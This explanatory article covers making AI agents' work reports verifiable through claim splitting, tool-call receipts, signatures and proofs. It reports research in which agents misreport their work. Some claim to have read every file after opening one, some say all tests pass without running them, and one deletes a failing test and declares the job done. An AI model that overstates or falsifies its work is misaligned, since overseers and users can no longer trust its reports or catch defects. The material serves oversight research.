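# Requiring AI agents to link each claim to checkable evidence

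## Why an agent's report needs evidence behind it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, search the web, edit files and query databases, and it can work for hours with little supervision. People use agents most in software engineering, but also for research, data analysis and customer support. When an agent finishes, it reports what it did and found. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the work, usually without having watched the agent do it. Requiring evidence for the statements in the report is one proposed way to make that decision safer.

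### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

A job starts with a request in ordinary language. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured instruction such as "open this file" or "run this command". The model can't carry out the call itself, so a surrounding program does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, calls this program the agent harness. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model picks another call. This loop continues until the model writes a closing message, which is the work report.

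By the time an agent has written its report, the harness has also kept a trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls and what they returned. The agent has also left the world in some final state, meaning the files, databases and settings as they now stand. Anthropic illustrates the difference between the report and the final state with an agent that books flights. The agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but writing that sentence doesn't change the airline's database, and the outcome depends on whether that database holds a reservation.

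Work reports are also very short compared with the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims, each a statement that could be checked and found true or false. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave some actions out, but a developer can't tell from a sparse report that something went wrong, because nearly all reports are sparse. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

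People often read the agent's report and little else. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at one large technology company, and found that they aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, a small formative study, Catalan, Monderin and Dizon (2026) found that engineers' engagement with a coding agent declined as the task went on, so attention may be lowest when the report arrives. Other agents also rely on these reports. An agent that picks up a job the next day depends on the record of earlier work, and a false claim can then spread into later work, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding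 Agents*.

### Three claims and what could back them

In a hypothetical example, an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they press the "pay" button twice. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug, test the fix and release it. An hour later the agent replies, "Fixed the bug, all tests pass, deployed."

Each of those three claims needs a different artifact, meaning a stored item that can serve as evidence, such as a log entry, a command's output, a file or a passage in a source.

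For "fixed the bug", test outputs showing that pressing "pay" twice fails on the old code and passes on the new code are better evidence than a list of changed lines, which only proves that the agent changed something. For "all tests pass", the engineer would want the output of the shop's whole test suite, run on the exact version of the code that was deployed, with the number of tests run and the number skipped. "Deployed" is a claim about the final state, so the best evidence is a version number from the live shop's servers that matches the version the agent tested.

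The claims also differ in how directly a trace can support them. "I edited the payment file" describes an action, so it can be linked to the tool call that made the edit. "All tests pass" describes an outcome, so it has to be linked to an action that verified the outcome, and sometimes the agent took no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a real session in which an agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only run text searches over the test files and had never run the tests. About a third of the claims in their sessions were outcome claims, which are the ones readers most need to check.

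### Four ways to doubt an artifact

Even if the agent in the shop example attaches test output to its claim that "all tests pass", the engineer still has four concerns, and resolving one does not resolve the others.

The test output in an agent's report might be fake. A language model can write "312 passed, 0 failed" without running any tests, and the line would look the same as real output. Linked output has integrity if it exists, nobody has altered it, and it comes from where the link points. Its integrity is easier to trust when the harness or a separate test server stored it somewhere the agent can't write.

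The output might also be real but not enough to prove the claim. Perhaps the agent ran only the 12 tests that concern payments, or ran all 312 and then edited the code again. Support means that an artifact's content is enough to establish the claim, with its full scope and conditions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent that was assigned to update a set of tests and declared them converted after deleting one it had failed to convert. Any test run after such a deletion can pass and produce authentic output, because the test that could have failed has been removed.

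A record is complete if it contains every relevant event, so that a missing entry means nothing happened. If the agent ran the shop's tests five times and they passed once, a link to only the passing run is accurate but misleading. Completeness matters even more for claims that something did *not* happen. The claim "I did not touch the customer database" has no log entry to link to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted such claims as supported when no log entry showed the agent touching the thing named. That's a reasonable rule, but it only works if the log captures every way the agent could have reached the database, including through a script whose inner steps might otherwise go unrecorded.

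Finally, the source itself can be wrong. The shop's deployment system may have logged a success while half the servers went on running the old code, so customers are still charged twice. An agent that links to this log entry has cited its evidence properly, since the entry is genuine and matches the agent's claim exactly, and no other entry is missing. For research agents, Anthropic similarly recommends separate checks on whether the retrieved sources support the claims and whether those sources are authoritative.

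A digital signature on the test output would deal with the first of these worries and do nothing for the rest.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of how often agents' reports differ from their traces. The researchers gave agents a collection of files, asked for a one-page brief based on a review of them, and compared what each agent wrote about its reading with the files it had actually opened. They planted defects in the files so that skipping one could have visible consequences.

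| Scenario | What the agent had to deliver | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | A brief on the main risks in a billing service | 100 code files | Four, including full card numbers stored and returned |
| Infrastructure review | A brief on a system's security and what to fix first | 100 code files | One: a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check | A go or no-go decision on releasing a payments service | 221 code files | Four, including a batch operation that checks permission only for the first account |
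| Proof review | A judgement on whether a mathematical appendix is ready to sign off | 240 proofs | Three incorrect proof steps |
| Sprint planning | A choice of what a software team must do in its next work period | 519 documents | Three, including a nightly backup that reports success while failing |

The failing backup is a small example of the "wrong source" problem. An agent that quoted the backup's own status message would have cited a real record but still misinformed its user.

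The researchers tested twelve agents. Eight ran on proprietary models (three Anthropic Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) inside their makers' own command-line products, and four ran on models with downloadable weights. Each agent attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code scenarios on security grounds, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each proprietary model could take in any whole collection at once with room to spare, so those eight agents could read everything.

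Scoring took two steps. First, software went through the trace and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file had appeared in a tool result. An agent could meet this very generous standard by glancing at the top of each file. If the agent had touched every file, the scoring stopped there. Otherwise, a separate language model classified the final message by whether the agent admitted that its review was partial, said nothing about the gap, or claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the silent reports and the false claims misleading.

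Even by the generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They gave a misleading report in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed complete coverage, and in 27.5% it did not disclose the omission. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate at 59.0%, and GPT-5.6-luna the highest at 96.2%.

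In one run of the proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Honest reports were possible on the same task. Claude Opus 5 wrote in one run that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its findings.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The skipped files explain the misses, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. The false claim does its harm afterwards, because it leads the user to believe that there is no need to look again. In the runs where agents admitted a partial review, they missed even more of the defects (76.8%), but their users knew that part of the collection still needed to be read.

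Smyth and colleagues ask only whether the final message reports work that the trace shows the agent didn't do. These figures therefore don't depend on whether the agent lied, lost track of its work or used "read" loosely, which a trace will rarely settle. They also don't depend on the quality of the brief, since an agent could find every defect and still overclaim. This seems the right choice for oversight, because an engineer who releases a faulty payments service because of a false "I read all 221 modules" is equally badly off whatever the reason for the false claim.

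Deciding what a sentence conveys still takes some judgement. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. The judge classed this as silence about the gap, though a stricter reader might have called it a false claim. When the researchers had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, it was unanimous on 91.1% of the incomplete runs, and most of the disagreements were between these two classes. Both count as misleading, so the disagreements barely affect the 80.4% figure.

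Having agents work more thoroughly can reduce the number of misleading reports without making the agents more open about what they missed. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers forbade subagents (helper agents that take on part of the job) in half the runs and required them in the other half. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from roughly 276 to 183, but only because fewer reviews had gaps, and the agents almost never mentioned the gaps that remained.

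The 80.4% figure shouldn't be applied to everyday use. It comes from only five scenarios, which the researchers deliberately made large and tedious because simpler collections didn't reliably bring out the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The worst cases look much rarer in ordinary use. The Transluce study found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, though "severe" is a far higher bar than failing to disclose an unread file. Newer models may also behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, a model that cheats less won't necessarily describe its work more accurately.

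OverclaimBench does show that a reader can't recover the facts from the report alone. The sentence "I read every file" looks the same whether the agent opened 240 files or one. Each time, the trace showed what the agent had done, but a user who reads only the final message never sees the trace. The proposal is therefore that every claim in a work report should carry a provenance link, a pointer to the exact artifact offered as its evidence, which someone other than the agent can check. But an agent that falsely claims to have read 240 proofs could just as easily attach a list of 240 file names, so a link might make a report more convincing without making it more reliable.

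## Choosing which claims need evidence, and what kind

Before linking a report to evidence, someone has to work out exactly what the report claims and what would establish each claim. For example, a list of 240 file names is the wrong kind of evidence for "I read all 240 proofs", because it shows only that the files exist, not that the agent opened any of them.

### Splitting a report into claims

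"Fixed the bug, all tests pass, deployed" splits into three claims at the commas. Many sentences are harder to split because the part that matters is a qualifier. Suppose the shop's agent had written, "All 312 tests pass on the release version, using the simulated payment provider." A checker who shortens this to "all tests pass" could accept a test run on last week's version as evidence.

Researchers who check facts in text written by language models have to decide how much of a sentence to treat as one claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. If a checker shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it loses the date and the exclusion, and may compare the number with a figure for a different year or territory. If the checker keeps the sentence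 whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim false. *TriQua* stores the core statement and each qualifier separately and marks each one, so a wrong year lowers the score by one point out of three. On 157 biographies, its scores were modestly closer to human scores than those of a method that keeps qualifiers inside the claim, with an average error 4–10% lower.

Large pieces can also let false claims through. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that accepted whole statements when it had evidence for only some of their parts. But smaller pieces aren't always better. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the benefit of splitting depends on the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

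For work reports, a sensible unit is one assertion with its qualifiers: which file or service, which version, under what conditions, and how much of the whole. Grading the qualifiers separately helps, but partial credit can mislead someone who is deciding whether to release software. If an agent reports that it ran all 312 tests on the release version but actually ran them on another version, most of its sentence is correct, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the code that customers will use passes.

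Sometimes the agent leaves out the qualifier and the reader supplies it. In a message about a release, "all tests pass" sounds like a claim about the released version. Claimify, a claim-splitting tool from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), puts implied context in brackets, so it would rewrite this claim as "All tests pass [on the released version]". The engineer can then see that the agent never wrote the bracketed part and that it's worth asking about.

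### What agents get wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied false and unsupported claims in SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. They started from 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had marked in 20,574 sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They compared each claim with the agent's records and classified 339 of them. They couldn't tell from the records what had happened in the other 56.

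| Category (share of claims) | Subtype | Share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Quantities | 3.2% | Giving a wrong count or measurement |
| | Action history | 3.8% | Claiming an action that didn't happen |
| | Check outcomes | 6.2% | Reporting a verdict that the check didn't give |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Source | 0.9% | Naming the wrong origin for information |
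| | Object | 3.8% | Crediting work on one feature to another |
| | Artifact state | 3.5% | Crediting results from one version to another |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Completeness | 32.4% | Calling work complete when a required part is missing |
| | Condition handling | 20.9% | Promising behaviour that fails under a condition the promise covers |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 16.5% | Treating an edit or a partial check as proof that the whole thing works |
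| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Causes | 7.4% | Presenting a guess about a cause as established |
| | Technical rules | 5.0% | Stating a false rule about how a tool behaves |

Some claims have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Overstated success is by far the largest category, and the agent had often done real work. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding, but the page itself still requested 100 results at a time.

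Requiring an admission let Yang and colleagues be fairly sure that each claim was a problem, but it also limited them to errors that a user had noticed. Tang and colleagues point out that when developers quietly work around a problem, the logs contain no sign of it. The table may therefore undercount the kinds of error that are hard to spot.

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined 435 work reports, at most one per session. They found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't fully support in 162 reports (37.24%), and more than one in 100 of those. That share is far higher than the roughly 2% of sessions in which the Transluce study found severe misrepresentation, but Yang and colleagues counted every unsupported claim, however minor. One of the cases they included is a miscounted to-do list.

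Even a small error can take a while to sort out. After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. The times exclude the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading or checking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some were probably annoyed by the broken software rather than by the report.

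### Real evidence for the wrong claim

Three of these cases show how an agent can have real evidence that doesn't establish its claim.

In the first, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch of code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done". But the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had created a new branch in the main copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again under the expected branch name, which also failed, and then found the right destination. The tests had passed and the push had succeeded, but neither showed whether the changes had reached the pull request. The identifier of the latest commit (saved version) on the pull request would have shown whether they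 had.

Another agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started. A health check isn't evidence about a new fix unless it identifies the version it checked.

The last case involves a linter, a program that looks for errors and untidy formatting in code. The agent filtered the linter's output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." The remaining line shows only that the linter ran, because the linter can print the same line alongside a list of problems. A later check did find a formatting error. The agent needed the full output to support its claim.

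A checker who asked only whether the evidence was authentic would have accepted all three reports. The checker also has to compare the details of each claim with those of its evidence: where the push went, which version of the service was running, and how much of the linter's output the agent kept.

### Matching evidence to the claim

The evidence a claim needs also depends on how the agent could know it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts agents' claims into six classes, adapted from the theory of knowledge in the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy: direct observation, inference, comparison, testimony from an outside source, absence, and claims with no grounding at all. In Basu's example, an assistant reads a user's email. "Alice sent you three emails" is a direct observation, which software can compare with what the email tool returned. "Alice seems worried about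 the deadline" is an inference from what she wrote. A system that could only mark claims true or false would have to either treat Alice's worry as a recorded fact or throw out a useful remark.

Work reports also contain many summaries and claims that something is true of every case. None of Basu's six classes is specifically for these, so the table below adds them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would establish it |
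|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | "The double-payment test passed" | The output of that test run |
| Summary | "I added 62 tests" | A list of the tests, or a count that software made from the files |
| Inference | "A slow network caused the double charge" | The observations behind it, and a test that rules out other causes |
| Comparison | "The new version is faster" | Timings of both versions under the same conditions |
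| Cited testimony | "The provider's manual recommends this setting" | The passage, from a page that the agent actually fetched |
| Absence | "No errors found" | An empty result from a search that covered every relevant place |
| Totality | "I read every file" | An independent list of the files, compared with the trace |
| Ungrounded | "This should be fine" | None, so the agent should label it as opinion |

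Several of these requirements are stricter than Basu's checks. For an inference, Basu's software confirms only that the starting facts exist, and an agent can still draw a wrong conclusion from true facts. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent blamed a silent audio player on a particular browser function. The silence was real, but the agent had never tested that function separately from the rest of the audio system. It then wrote a replacement that built successfully, but a successful build doesn't show what caused the silence.

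Summaries need evidence for every item they count. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports with claims such as "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests" where the log contained only a few file edits and a commit. The numbers may have been right, but nothing the agent did in the session could confirm them. A reader could check them against a list that software generated from the commit, but not from a link to one edited file.

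A checker shouldn't rely only on an agent's own labels to decide what evidence each claim needs, because a dishonest model could label every guess a direct observation. In Basu's system, the language model labels its own claims. On a benchmark of 1,800 constructed scenarios, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, because it keeps a signed receipt for every real call. It caught only 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, partly because catching them depends on the model's labels.

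### "No errors found" and "I read every file"

Suppose the shop's agent searches the payment log, gets no results, and adds, "No double charges since the release." Basu's check for claims of absence is whether the tool returned an empty result, so this claim would pass. But the engineer wouldn't know whether the search worked or how much it covered.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which presents a method for specifying and checking business agents, distinguishes between searches that found nothing, searches that failed, and searches that returned out-of-date information. In one example, an agent diagnoses "no outage" when it can't reach the monitoring system. If an agent writes only "none found" in its work report, the reader can't tell which kind of search took place.

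A search that runs properly and finds nothing still proves little if it covered only one of the shop's four servers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for answering "no" when the evidence contains no match. Let *S(q)* be everything the question asks about, and *S(E)* everything the evidence covers. The answer "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for *S(E)* and all of *S(q)* is within *S(E)*. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

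In one example, a model must determine whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is "unknown".

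Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models on 5,000 constructed examples. When the correct answer was "unknown", the models without special instructions wrongly answered "no" 37.2% (Qwen3.5-9B), 40.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76.0% (Gemma-4-12B) of the time. Telling a model to be cautious mostly replaced one error with another. When the researchers told Qwen, which already had the rule, to default to "unknown", its false "no" answers fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, but its needless "unknown" answers rose from 13.2% to 30.6%. Larger models may do better, but it seems safer to make the agent state exactly what it searched, so that someone else can compare the search with the scope of the claim.

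*GroundEval* (2026), a test for agents, includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" scores well only if it also searched the places where such a review would be.

The log also has to be complete, and *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) points out that searching all of a log doesn't show that nothing is missing from it. If the shop also takes telephone orders through a system that doesn't write to the payment log, the agent could read every line and still miss a double charge. The agent can support only the claim "no double charges in the website's payment log since the release", provided that this log is complete.

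Claims of totality are also absence claims, since "I read every file" means "there is no file that I didn't read". To check one, you need to compare a complete record of what the agent opened with a list of the files from a source other than the agent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* made this comparison for OverclaimBench and included the logs of any subagents in the record. Without those logs, a true claim could have looked false if the main agent had delegated some of the reading.

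The word "read" needs a definition too. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the lines. Those agents could truthfully have said that they opened every file, but not that they read every file in full.

### Rewriting a report, and scoring what it leaves out

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the artifact or version it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it, and anything still unverified. For the shop, "Fixed the bug, all tests pass, deployed" might become:

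> Pressing "pay" twice charged a test customer twice on version 41 and once on version 42. Version 42 passed 309 of the shop's 312 tests. I skipped the other three, which need the live payment provider. I released version 42 at 14:05, and at 14:10 two of the four servers were running it. I have not tried pressing "pay" twice with the live provider.

Each result can now link to one artifact: the double-payment test's output on each version, the full suite's output, and the version number from each server. The engineer also learns that the release is half finished and that nobody has tried the fix with real payments.

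An agent could also avoid false claims by writing much less. The report "I made some changes to the payment code, please test them" is accurate but tells the engineer almost nothing. If a scoring system penalises only false claims, this vague report scores as well as the careful one and takes less work. It is also safer for the agent, because each added detail could be wrong.

Language models can learn to make fewer claims when they are rewarded for accuracy. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions and gave the main reward only if every claim in an answer was correct. For one model answering from a supplied document, the share of correct claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The average answer went from about twelve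 correct claims to about six, even though the reward included a small penalty for uninformative answers. When the researchers rewarded the number of claims directly, answers grew longer but less accurate.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to count omissions, by adding a measure of coverage. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims have support, its precision is *P = S/T*. Its recall is *R = min(1, S/K)*, where *K* is the number of supported claims a good answer should contain. The combined score, *2PR/(P + R)*, is high only if both are high. With *K* = 10, an answer with two claims, both supported, has perfect precision but a combined score of 0.33. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9.

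However, this formula rewards any true claim, including useless ones. Amatya and colleagues examined a training method that rewarded supported claims regardless of relevance, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. An agent could similarly raise its score by listing every file it opened.

A better approach is to decide in advance what the report must contain. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) presents a reward that measures recall against a list of required items, each weighted by importance. Padding lowers precision, because only statements that are correct and necessary count towards it. For the shop, suppose the required items are the double-payment result, the test results, the three skipped tests, the unfinished release and the untried live provider. With equal weights, three reports on the same work would score as follows.

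| Report | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated: "Fixed the bug, all tests pass, deployed" | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.25 |
| Over-hedged: "The double-payment test now passes. Please check everything else" | 1 | 1/5 | 0.33 |
| Faithful: the rewritten report above | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This generously counts "fixed the bug" as supported. Precision alone can't separate the over-hedged report from the faithful one, but the combined score can. Yang and colleagues suggest using this kind of comparison to test a scoring system. All three reports should get the same credit for the task, since the work is identical, but different scores for reporting. The same principle applies to corrections. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button, it had added only supporting code. A good correction keeps the places the agent did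 update and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the updates the agent did make.

Software can misjudge whether a report mentions a required item. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers 739 trials in which an agent damaged a database. The researchers used software to check whether the agent's final report named something it had changed. The agent wrote no report in 123 trials. The software flagged 49 of the other 616 reports for missing or denying the damage, but when the researchers read those 49, they found that 23 were accurate. One of the 23 named the table that the agent had deleted and then mentioned that another table was untouched. The researchers didn't review the reports that passed, so some of those may also have left out damage.

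The list of required items should come from the user's request and the trace, because an agent that writes its own list can leave out the same things it left out of its report.

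## Recording the evidence and tying claims to it

If an agent writes both its report and the record used as evidence for it, comparing the two only shows whether they are consistent.

### Who writes the record

When the shop's agent releases version 42, it may write "released at 14:05" in a notes file, the harness logs the release command and its output, and each server logs which version it started. The reader has to trust something different to rely on each of these records.

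| Writer | Typical record | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A notes file describing its progress | That the agent describes its own work accurately, which is the point in question |
| The harness | The trace of tool calls and results | That the harness logs every call correctly, and that the agent can't edit the log or act without the harness |
| An outside system | A mail gateway's list of the emails it delivered | That the system logs accurately, that the agent can't alter the log, and that every relevant action passes through the system |

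An agent's notes are worth keeping because they may be the only record of why it chose one approach over another, but they are weak evidence of what it did. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats them as self-reports, which are useful but not enough to show that nothing is missing.

A harness is ordinary software with no stake in the report, so its trace is much better evidence. But a harness can lose events by accident. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. SWE-agent rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the saved records still looked complete.

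Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that the framework writes itself, adding entries without changing earlier ones. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a second model from another company gave the same classification for fifteen of the sixteen.

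Outside systems don't depend on the harness, but each records only its own part of the work. A mail gateway, for example, has no record of edited files. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate component that must sign every call an agent makes to a service using login credentials, so it can record all of those calls and whether it allowed each one. Editing a local file needs no credentials, so the component doesn't observe those edits directly. It can accept the harness's reports of them, but it labels these entries "runtime-reported" so that readers can tell which ones depend on the harness.

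The service that receives an agent's request can also write the record. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), a service that carries out a request signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and submits it to a transparency log, a list that outsiders can check for later changes. The drawback is that every service has to take part. *VET Your Agent* (2025) instead uses notarised transcripts of the encrypted connection between an agent and a website, and reports that calls made this way typically take less than three times as long as direct ones.

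For the shop, the engineer should get the version number from the servers but can rely on the harness for the edits and test runs. An independent writer is most valuable for the few actions that would do real damage if the harness got them wrong.

### A receipt, field by field

A receipt is a record of one tool call, written by the software that ran the call. Basu proposes receipts that use a hash and a keyed signature, both standard in cryptography.

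A hash function turns any data, from one word to a whole database, into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the harness stores the hash of a test output today, an engineer can hash the output file next month and compare the two hashes to see whether the file has changed.

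Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who made it. To show that a receipt came from the harness, the harness puts the receipt's fields and a secret key through a function called HMAC, which returns a code that nobody can produce without the key. The model never sees the key, so it can write text that looks like a receipt but can't give it a valid code.

A receipt for the shop's test run on version 42 would look like this.

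| Field | Content | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number | Find the call that a claim cites |
| Tool name | "run tests" | See which tool ran |
| Input hash | Hash of the command and its settings | Confirm which command the agent gave |
| Output hash | Hash of the full raw output | Confirm that the stored output hasn't changed |
| Result count | 312 | Compare it with the number in the report |
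| Facts | 309 passed, 3 skipped | Compare them with the claim |
| Time and duration | 13:52, four minutes | See whether the run came after the last edit |
| Signature | HMAC code | Confirm that a holder of the key made the receipt |

The receipt holds only a hash of the output, so someone also has to keep the output itself. A reader can use the hash to check that a file is the right one, but not to recreate a lost file.

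As printed, Basu's design also leaves the result count and the facts unsigned. The signature covers only the identifier, the tool name, both hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change "309 passed" to "312 passed" and the signature would still verify, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate it. An easy fix is to sign every field, or to extract the facts again from the raw output, which the output hash protects.

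Another limit of HMAC is that checking a code takes the same key as making it, so an outside auditor who can check receipts can also forge them. A public-key signature is better in this case, because the harness signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Notarized Agents* uses signatures of this kind.

In Basu's system, the harness gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier. When the model labels the claims in its reply, it also names the receipt behind each one. Software then looks up each receipt, checks its signature, and compares the numbers and names in the claim with those in the receipt. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

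Basu's 1,800 test scenarios consist of 600 correct replies and 1,200 replies with one inserted error, spread evenly over six kinds of error and four languages. The software caught 94.2% of fabricated tool references, 91.3% of false statements that a search found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of citations to web pages that the agent never fetched. It raised false alarms on 4% of the correct replies and added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught only 45% of the errors, with 12% false alarms and a delay of three to five seconds.

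Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%, so the lower figure seems safer. The errors were also artificial. Real agents may distort a tool's output more subtly, for example with a misleading paraphrase that gets every number right.

The system assumes that the model cooperates. Models followed the labelling instructions in about 85% to 92% of replies, and the software treats an unlabelled reply as having no evidence. A model that deliberately mislabelled its guesses still couldn't invent a tool call or change a count without risking detection, because those checks don't depend on the labels. But an agent can run a real tool in a way that produces misleading output, and the receipt for that output would still pass verification.

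### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographic proof offers a much stronger guarantee than a receipt but requires much more computation. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private parts, such as its model weights. It could prove, for example, that the advertised model, and not a cheaper substitute, produced a given reply.

Basu dismissed such proofs for everyday agents partly because they took minutes per query. They are now more practical, though they still take far longer than 15 milliseconds. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved one complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of work by a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Proving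 took 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens. At that price, a long agent session of a million tokens would cost about $16 to prove, not counting the extra work that long contexts need.

Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, so the proofs aren't zero-knowledge and suit models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights secret.

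Basu's other objection would apply even if proofs took little computation. A proof of this kind shows that a particular model produced the sentence "all tests pass" from particular inputs. The proof would still be valid if the model had written that sentence without running the tests. *zkAgent* also ties each tool output to an authenticated execution, so the provider can't feed the model invented results, but the model can still misreport a genuine one. For someone reading a work report, a simple comparison between the report and the receipts is therefore more useful than a computationally demanding proof of how the model produced the text. Proofs make more sense when the reader distrusts the company running the model.

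### When a valid citation and a valid log don't match

Suppose the shop's agent ran the full test suite on version 41 yesterday and all 312 tests passed. Today it edits the code, runs a few tests on version 42, and reports "all 312 tests pass" with a link to yesterday's output. The linked file is genuine and its hash is correct, and today's log is also genuine and unaltered. A checker who verifies the file and the log separately finds nothing wrong, because neither check shows whether yesterday's output supports today's claim.

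Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this with a joint receipt that ties four things together.

- The claim anchor gives the exact place in the log where the agent made the claim: the number of the event, the text field within it, and the first and last characters. It also includes a hash of the claim. The checker copies out those characters and confirms that they match.
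- The source span gives the exact passage offered as evidence, with its document, position, quotation and hash.
- The ordered execution is a hash of every event up to and including the answer, in order, so adding, removing or moving an event changes it.
- The source version records which version of the document the agent saw, and whether it had permission to see it.

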